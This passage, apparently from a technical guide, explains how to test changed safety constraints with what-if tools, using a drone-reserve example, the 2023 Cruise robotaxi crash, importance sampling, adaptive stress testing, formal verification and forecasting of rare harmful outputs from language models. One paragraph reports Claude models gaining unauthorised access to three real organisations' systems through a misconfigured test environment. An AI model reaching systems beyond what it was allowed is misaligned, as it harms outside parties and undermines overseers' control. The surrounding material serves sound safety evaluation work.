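(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

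*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Runs without a crash | Upper bound on the crash rate | Chance of missing the headwind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 86% |
| 100 | 3% | 61% |
| 300 | 1% | 22% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5% |

After 100 clean runs, the operator can say only that the crash rate is probably below 3%, or one flight in 33. That limit is six times the true rate, but it is a much better guide than "no crashes". To claim a rate below one crash in 10,000 flights, the operator would need about 30,000 clean runs.

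Testing more reserves does not necessarily cover more weather, because a tool may replay the same 100 simulated days for each one to make the comparison fair. Testing four reserves then produces 400 simulated flights but covers only 100 days of weather. If none of those days has a headwind, every reserve looks safe.

### A model that omits something

If the planning model has no wind, the operator will miss crashes caused by a headwind, however many flights the tool simulates. After 10,000 simulated flights without a crash, the rule of three correctly gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the crash rate, but only for flights without wind. The real drone, with a 5-minute reserve, crashes on 0.5% of flights, almost 17 times that bound.

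Asking the same tool in different ways doesn't help either. The hypothetical plan, the list of conflicts and the forecast may all indicate that B and D fit within 55 minutes, but they take their flying times from the same model. Even a proof that every allowed flight keeps its reserve depends on that model.

Real flights can reveal an omission, but slowly. Suppose an operator thinks that only such headwinds could make the drone crash, and that there is a 50% chance they occur. The drone then flies B and D 100 times without crashing. The chance of this is 61% if the headwinds occur and 100% if they don't, so the operator's estimate that they occur should fall from 50% to 0.61/(0.61 + 1), or about 38%. A hundred simulated flights without wind should leave the estimate at 50%, because the simulation would give the same result whether or not the headwinds occur.

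### Situations nobody asks about

In many what-if tools, the operator chooses each situation rather than drawing it at random, so whether a hazard gets tested, however rare it is, depends on whether someone thinks of it. For example, the tool might have a wind setting that the operator never changes.

Combinations are especially easy to overlook. Suppose a light headwind lengthens every task by 5%, and a cold battery cuts the possible flying time from 60 minutes to 57. The plan of B and D works with the headwind alone, when it takes 57.75 of the 60 minutes, and with the cold battery alone, when it takes 55 of the 57. With both, it needs 57.75 minutes but has only 57, so the drone crashes. An operator could test ten such conditions separately in ten runs, but there are 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in all.

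People may also dismiss a situation because it seems too unlikely to be worth testing. This can be reasonable for one hazard, but doing it habitually is dangerous because the risks add up. If a drone faces 50 independent hazards and each causes a crash on 1 flight in 10,000, it will crash on about 1 flight in 200. An operator who considers the hazards one at a time could reject all 50 as too rare.

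### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A crash in San Francisco shows how an incomplete model and a failure of imagination can combine. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. Within a tenth of a second it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

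Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the collision for the investigation that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published. The taxi's response to a collision depended partly on where the impact occurred, which its software worked out from the last recorded positions of nearby objects. The pedestrian was so close to the car that its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, pointing towards the next lane. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it had the taxi pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

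The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the position and moved the car forward. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, so a search for broken components would have found nothing.

Before the first impact, the software tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. It checked whether either would enter the taxi's path, but not whether they might hit each other.

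*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that Cruise staff used terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the robotaxi could have tracked the pedestrian. Some said it would have been unreasonable to expect the other car to hit her and throw her into the robotaxi's lane. These comments show how easily people can treat an unlikely chain of events as outside what a system has to handle, although staff made them after the crash, so they do not prove that designers had considered the situation and rejected it. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, concludes that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

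The situation was also so rare that it was hard to find by driving. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles because of this defect. To have a 95% chance of meeting one such collision, a fleet would have to drive three times that distance, or 30 million to 300 million miles. The taxi in the crash had about 5,091 miles on its odometer. If all 950 recalled systems had been in cars driven that far, the fleet would have covered about 4.8 million miles and had a 5% to 38% chance of meeting such a collision.

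A what-if tool that worked only from the rules would probably have hidden the problem. If an operator had asked about a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the tool would have shown an emergency stop, because that was the intended response. If the operator had asked what would happen if the software failed to recognise a person, the result would also have looked reassuring, because the rules treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

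Such a test fails because it assumes that the software knows where the person is. To expose the error, a tool would have had to simulate the sensors and the collision detector with someone lying close to the front bumper. It would also have needed the car's actual map to reproduce the error about the lane. Either a person would have had to think of this case, or the tool would have had to generate it.

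Cruise did investigate such cases after the crash. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, says that engineers spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running extensive simulations of comparable circumstances. The company says its updated software would have kept the car stationary. This suggests that simulation could have revealed the danger earlier, but the engineers knew what to simulate because the crash had already happened.

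### Plans at the edge of a relaxed constraint

The drone crashes in the headwind only because the planner uses the extra time that a smaller reserve allows. With a 5-minute reserve, the drone would get home if it still flew A and D. But B and D are worth more, so an optimising planner switches to them and leaves no spare time beyond the reserve.

A plan that takes *m* minutes can tolerate a slowdown of up to 60/*m* − 1. With a 15-minute reserve, the best plans take 45 minutes, so they can tolerate 33%. The limit falls to 20% for A and D, 9% for B and D, and zero for A, B and C. When the operator changes one number, the planner produces a plan with much less room for error.

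This can mislead an operator who tests a new limit on old plans. Suppose the operator takes last month's flights, all of which did A and D, and checks whether they would have survived the headwind with a 5-minute reserve. They all would have, because the reserve setting doesn't change how long those flights take. The test doesn't cover the flights the planner will choose under the new limit.

Optimisation also favours tasks whose flying times the model understates. Suppose task B takes 30 minutes but the model lists 25. With 55 minutes for work, the planner chooses B and D, which actually take 60 minutes and use up the whole reserve even without wind. With the correct figure, it would have chosen A and D. The opposite mistake does less harm. If B takes 25 minutes but the model lists 30, the planner avoids B and the drone loses one point of value.

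Even if a model overstates flying times as often as it understates them, the planner will tend to choose plans that look shorter than they are. Relaxing a constraint can make this worse by giving the planner more plans to choose from. The plan with the highest apparent value, among the many that seem to fit, may rank first because of an error.

### A constraint that is not in force

The what-if tool and the drone may have different settings. Suppose the operator tests a reserve of 10 minutes, but someone configures the drone to keep 10% of its battery, which is only 6 minutes of flying time. The drone plans each day's flight itself and now has 54 minutes for work, but the best plan is still A and D. The operator sees the expected plan and has no reason to suspect the setting is wrong.

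The tool applied the 10-minute reserve correctly in every answer, but the drone did not have that constraint. On another day, the most valuable combination of tasks might take 53 minutes. The tool would reject it for breaking the reserve, but the drone would fly it. In the headwind, the flight would need 63.6 minutes, and the drone would crash.

An operator who sees a permission rule in the results of Microsoft's What If tool could assume that it will block an agent, without noticing that the rule is in report-only mode and won't be enforced.

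Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations because a misconfiguration had given internet access to test machines that were meant to be isolated. A what-if tool that assumed the machines were isolated could not have revealed the misconfiguration, but checking their actual connections could have.

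### When exploration creates false assurance

Exploration still exposes errors that nobody would otherwise see. Margrave, for example, exposed grading permissions that the university had not intended. Without a what-if tool, an operator might choose a drone's reserve out of habit and never look at the resulting plans. With B and D on the screen, a colleague can at least ask what happens when it is windy.

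This defence is strongest for errors that affect many plans. If an error shows up in 1 plan out of 10, an operator who tries 20 varied and independent queries has an 88% chance of seeing it. If it shows up in 1 out of 200, the chance is only about 10%. Operators therefore find and correct common errors first. As they do, the tool surprises them less often, and they may conclude that the constraint set is safe even though rarer errors remain.

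The greatest risk is that someone will relax a constraint because of a clean result. Without a tool, an operator might have left the reserve at 10 minutes, and the drone would have survived the headwind. With a tool that doesn't model wind, the same operator might cut the reserve to 5 minutes to gain a point per flight. If the drone flies every day, it has an 84% chance of crashing at least once within a year.

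The smaller reserve could still be a sensible choice if drones were cheap and a crash could not hurt anyone. It gains about 200 points for each drone lost, roughly what a drone earns in 15 flights. With no reserve, the gain is about 600 points, or 40 flights' worth. An operator could reasonably accept or reject either trade-off, but wouldn't see it if the tool showed a crash rate of zero.

Trying many constraint sets can create false assurance even if the model is complete. Suppose an operator tests 20 different sets with 100 new simulated flights each, and every set has a true crash rate of 3%. Each set has about a 5% chance of showing no crashes, so the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is 62%. That set's record would be largely due to luck, so an operator who chooses it needs to run it on fresh flights before applying the rule of three.

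Confidence is a poor safeguard against any of this, since in the experiments on temporal logic it was hardly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A better test is whether an unsafe constraint set would probably have produced a different result. For the headwind, runs without wind provide no evidence, however many there are. With wind in the model, 100 runs provide weak evidence and 598 provide much stronger evidence.

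It makes sense to demand more evidence for a tool's answer when it supports reducing the drone's reserve than when it supports increasing it, because a needlessly large reserve lowers the value by only a few points. But tightening a constraint can also remove options the drone needs in an emergency. If the drone may land only at its base, for example, it can't make an emergency landing elsewhere, which makes the headwind more dangerous.

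Cruise could have prevented the dragging by keeping its cars stationary after every collision, but a stopped car can block traffic or an ambulance. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over automatically. Blocked streets were frequent and visible, while the danger of moving with someone under the car appeared only in a very rare collision. An operator who compared the two responses over ordinary days would have seen mainly the advantages of pulling over.

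## Searching for the cases that exploration misses

A headwind may take a long time to turn up in ordinary simulated flights. A tool can instead simulate rare conditions more often than they occur, steer the simulation towards a crash, or prove that no crash is possible in the model. The operator can also try a new constraint on real activity before relying on it.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three aims for searches in simulation: finding any disturbance that makes the system fail, finding the most likely one, and estimating how often the system fails. An operator choosing a reserve needs an example of a crash to see what to fix, and a crash rate to judge whether crashes are likely enough to matter.

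### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* simulates rare conditions unusually often and then corrects for having done so. The tool needs a simulator, the real probability p(x) of each set of conditions x, and another distribution q(x) from which it draws the conditions instead. Its output is an estimate of the failure rate:

(1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, and f(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The weight p/q reduces the contribution of conditions that the tool simulated too often.

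With a 5-minute reserve, the drone crashes in the headwind, which blows on 1 flight in 200. If the tool simulates the headwind in half the runs, each crash has a weight of 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. In 100 runs, about 50 flights crash, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.01/100 = 0.005, the true rate.

The weighted runs give a more precise estimate. With 100 ordinary runs, the standard error is √(0.005 × 0.995/100), or about 0.007, which is larger than the crash rate itself. With the weighted runs, it is 0.01 × √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.0005. Ordinary simulation would need almost 20,000 runs to be as precise.

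However, the standard error does not account for wrong inputs. If the headwind actually blows on 1 flight in 100, the tool will still report a crash rate of about 0.5%, half the true figure, with the same small standard error. If the simulator does not model wind, no choice of q will help, because no run can include the headwind.

A poor choice of q can also hide other failures. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that q must be able to produce every kind of failure. Suppose a faulty sensor also makes the drone crash on 1 calm flight in 1,000. A tool that simulates the headwind every time will never produce this crash. If it simulates the headwind in half of its 100 runs, only 50 are calm, so the chance of finding the sensor crash is about 5%, compared with almost 10% in ordinary simulation.

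Testers often don't know which conditions to simulate more frequently. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses a trained generative model to search for a good sampling distribution q, and tests this in simulations of autonomous racing and of aircraft avoiding collisions with the ground.

The same estimator works for rare answers from a language model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made altered copies of several models, adding a vector to their internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They sampled answers from a copy and weighted each one by how much more or less likely the original model was than the copy to produce it. The results matched those of ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

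Their experiments also show that one answer per request is a weak test. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered each of 313 harmful requests once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. The share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer was 74% when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request.

This form of the method requires access to the model's internals, so an operator could not apply it to a model available only as an online service. It also estimates the risk for only one request, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

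### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the conditions that cause a failure. The tool needs a simulator, the probabilities of possible disturbances and a definition of failure. It returns the likeliest sequence of disturbances it can find that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the objective as

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T−1 | s_T−1),

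subject to the final state s_T being a failure. Here x_t is the disturbance at step t, such as a gust of wind, and s_t is the state of the simulation.

The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The program receives a bonus if the run ends in failure and otherwise a penalty equal to the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the run was from failing. At each earlier step, its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances earn lower rewards. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities in the objective.

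For the drone, the miss distance could be the flying time left at landing. When it flies B and D, the drone can land safely with either a light headwind or a cold battery, but it crashes with both. A tool that only counts crashes gets no information from a flight with just one of these conditions. A stress test receives a smaller penalty for that flight, because either condition cuts the flying time left from 5 minutes to about 2, and the smaller penalty steers the test towards trying both. Nobody has to list the combination beforehand, but the simulator must include both conditions.

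Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In several of those 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded to the first instruction.

The search chose the pilots' manoeuvres to bring about a collision, so the 18% is not a collision rate. In one set of almost 6 million ordinary simulated encounters, another version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 1 in 5,700. The other 82 searches found no near collision, but that doesn't prove those encounters safe, because the searches may have missed one.

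In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the commercial driving software of a self-driving truck. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the search added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Collisions in test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random simulation | None | 2,000 | 0% |
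| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |

The random runs took 26 hours, while training the stress test took 9. By the rule of three, 2,000 runs without a collision would support an upper bound of about 0.15% on the collision rate. The two results are compatible because collisions may be very rare and still easy to cause deliberately.

The stress test did not find the most likely collisions, though. Warner and colleagues also tried a method that trains a generative model on the runs that came closest to collision. This method produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but the position errors that caused them were far more likely and more varied than the stress test's. The stress test had converged on a few patterns and added errors that were not needed to cause a collision. Even with the generative method, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of the nine collisions,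 so only five pointed to a fault in its planning.

The researchers chose the size of the position errors to represent an accuracy requirement and did not measure a real sensor. They also did not test whether the same failures would occur on the road. An operator who gets a long list of simulated collisions therefore needs to check how likely they are and how much they differ from one another before deciding what to change.

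A single search can also stop too early. If the strong headwind occurs on 1 drone flight in 200 and the light headwind with a cold battery on 1 in 500, a successful search returns only the strong headwind. To find the other case, the operator would have to search again, for example with an extra reward for failures unlike those already found.

Lee and colleagues' *differential* version is especially useful for comparing constraint sets. It runs two simulators with the same random inputs and rewards a failure in the new system only if the old one avoids it. Suppose the operator compares reserves of 10 and 5 minutes. In the strong headwind, the drone with the larger reserve just gets home and the other one crashes, so the search would report this case. If the battery is also cold, both crash, and the search would get no reward for finding the case. The operator therefore still needs an ordinary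 stress test to judge whether either reserve is safe enough.

### Formal verification

*Formal verification* tries to prove that a property holds in every case a model allows. It needs a mathematical model and a precise statement of the property, and it can return a proof, a counterexample or no answer. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) contrast it with testing, which checks only selected settings and inputs.

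For the drone, a simple proof shows that a 10-minute reserve prevents a crash for every plan, including plans made of tasks that nobody has thought of yet, provided that tasks take at most 20% longer than planned. If the reserve is *r* minutes, any allowed plan has a planned time of at most 60 − *r* minutes, so the flight takes at most 1.2 × (60 − *r*) minutes. This is no more than 60 if *r* is at least 10. A 5-minute reserve is not enough. The plan of B and D is a counterexample, because it would take 66 minutes with a 20% overrun.

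A reserve of 8 minutes also fails this check, but testing only today's plan would not reveal the failure. The best plan for today's tasks would still be A and D, which gets home. On another day, the best tasks might fill all 52 available minutes and take more than 62 minutes in the headwind.

The proof depends on the property as well as the model. With a 10-minute reserve, the drone may land with an empty battery, so "never crashes" is true but "always lands with at least 10 minutes left" is not. To guarantee the second property, the operator would need a planning reserve of about 18.3 minutes.

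The proof guarantees nothing outside the model. If the headwind makes tasks take 25% longer, a 50-minute plan takes 62.5 minutes and the drone crashes. This proof also doesn't use probabilities, so it cannot show whether the extra protection is worth the lost value.

Larger systems also have too many states to check exhaustively. Lee and colleagues explain that engineers therefore often simplify the model or verify only part of the system. If a program fails to find a proof, the property may still be true.

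Checking only the worst case can miss failures in milder conditions. It is enough for the drone because a stronger headwind always lengthens the same flight, but *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that for self-driving cars, passing a critical test does not generally imply passing less critical ones. The drone would have the same problem if an update made it skip its second task whenever the first ran at least 15% late. In a headwind that adds 20% to flight time, it would do only B and land after 30 minutes. In one that adds 10%, which a worst-case test would leave out, it would continue with D and crash because the flight would take 60.5 minutes.

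### Trial running and limited release

*Trial running* tests new constraints on live activity instead of in simulation. The tool records what the constraints would have changed but does not enforce them. Amazon's log-only mode and Microsoft's report-only mode do this for permission rules. *Controlled Update of Software Components* (2021) describes a similar approach to software updates, in which the old and new versions run in parallel on real requests.

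Checking new constraints against a system's logs can reveal requests and conditions that nobody thought to simulate, but the system produced those logs under the old constraints. Suppose a new rule would have blocked an office agent from deleting 40 files last week. The log shows what the agent did after deleting them, but a blocked agent might have stopped, asked for help or overwritten the files with blank ones. After the first request that the new rule would have denied, the rest of the log may describe a run that would not have happened.

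Relaxing a rule causes a different problem. If an agent has never had permission to send private files, it may never have tried. The log would then contain few requests that the new permission affects, even if the agent would use it every day.

The drone's planner should compute each day's plan under the 5-minute reserve while the drone flies the usual plan, because replaying old flights would not test a new reserve. Afterwards, the tool could use the recorded wind to estimate whether the unflown plan would have got the drone home, though it would still need a model of how wind affects the tasks that the drone did not fly.

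Rare cases also take time to appear. A drone that flies once a day would need more than a year and a half to make the 598 flights required to be fairly sure of meeting a headwind. Ten drones could make those flights in 60 days, but if they all fly in the same weather, they provide little more evidence about headwinds than one drone would in that time.

*Limited release* enforces the new constraints on a small part of the system and shows how that part actually responds. Suppose an operator has 100 drones and gives five of them the smaller reserve for 20 days. If headwinds strike flights independently, the expected loss is half a drone, compared with ten if the whole fleet had changed. But those 100 flights have a 61% chance of finishing without a crash, so a crash-free result is weak evidence for extending the change. Limited release is unsuitable where one failure could seriously hurt someone,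 unless other evidence already shows the risk is acceptably low.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model may answer billions of requests, far more than any team can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the riskiest requests at that scale from a small test set. They estimate each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance *p* that it would produce unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. A test set can then reveal something about risk even if no failure occurs.

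The method has three steps:

1. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as the request becomes riskier.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where S(ψ) is the share of requests scoring above ψ.
3. Extend the line to the score that only 1 request in *n* exceeds, ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert it back into a probability.

In a simplified example with two measured points, the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The quantity −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The straight line implies that it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests.

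| Requests | Chance for the riskiest request | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

The forecast assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, that the test set is large enough to reach the extreme part of that distribution, and that the line continues beyond the data. Users who change their requests to get round a model's safeguards would violate the first assumption.

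Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets, so the experiments do not show how well the method predicts risks across billions of requests.

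Later tests on real requests gave worse results. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took user messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the forecast can fail badly if the test set lacks a rare kind of request that appears in deployment. Similarly, an operator could score 100 of the drone's flights by how close each came to crashing, but those flights would probably include no headwind, so the line would describe only differences between calm days. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest risks follow the line more closely. This greatly reduced forecast errors in their main experiments, but the operator must be able to retrain the model.

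Other methods estimate how often a particular rare output occurs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared such methods on small models, using outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for a triggering input often found none and estimated zero. A method that recombines the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. An overestimate may be preferable for a deployment decision, because a false zero can be mistaken for proof of safety.

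### Running the searches when a constraint changes

A what-if tool could start these searches whenever the operator saves a new constraint. Suppose the operator cuts the drone's reserve from 10 minutes to 5. The tool would first show the new plan, then try to prove that the drone gets home under every allowed plan. Next, it would run a differential stress test to look for crashes that the smaller reserve causes. It could then use importance sampling to simulate the conditions behind those crashes more often and estimate the crash rate. Trial running would come last because it takes days or months.

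The tool should save every failure it finds and replay it after later changes. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes how running the same tests on successive versions exposes improvements and deteriorations. The tool also has to look for differences that nobody has listed, as in change-impact analysis for permission rules, because a new constraint can lead the planner to choose plans with weaknesses that the old failures don't cover.

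A what-if tool may not have to start each search from scratch. Warner and colleagues reused their trained stress test after increasing or decreasing the distance at which the truck encountered the other vehicle by five metres, and every run ended in a collision. Sitorus and colleagues trained a search to steer other ships towards a collision, and report that it can also be effective against a different version of the ship's collision-avoidance system.

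The results need to appear with their limits. For the 5-minute reserve, a report might look like this:

| Check | Result | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for delays of up to 20% | Fails: B and D take 66 minutes | Longer delays and battery faults |
| Differential stress test | New crash in a strong headwind | Crashes that also occur with a 10-minute reserve |
| Importance sampling, 100 runs | Crash rate of 0.4% to 0.6% | Errors in the assumed frequency of headwinds |
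| Trial running, 30 days | No predicted crash | Strong headwinds, because none occurred |

A single coverage score would hide these differences. "100% covered" might mean that the tool tested all 45 pairs of ten listed conditions, but no combinations of three and no conditions missing from the list. The report should state what each percentage counts. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses guarantees that separate the accuracy of an estimate from the confidence that the random samples support it. A what-if tool could display both figures.

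Existing tools do parts of this work. Lee and colleagues' differential search compares two versions of a system, and the framework by Sitorus and colleagues lets engineers replace the system under test without redesigning the rest. To use either to test the drone's reserve, a developer would have to connect the operator's constraint editor to the simulator, so that saving a new value updates the planner and starts the search.
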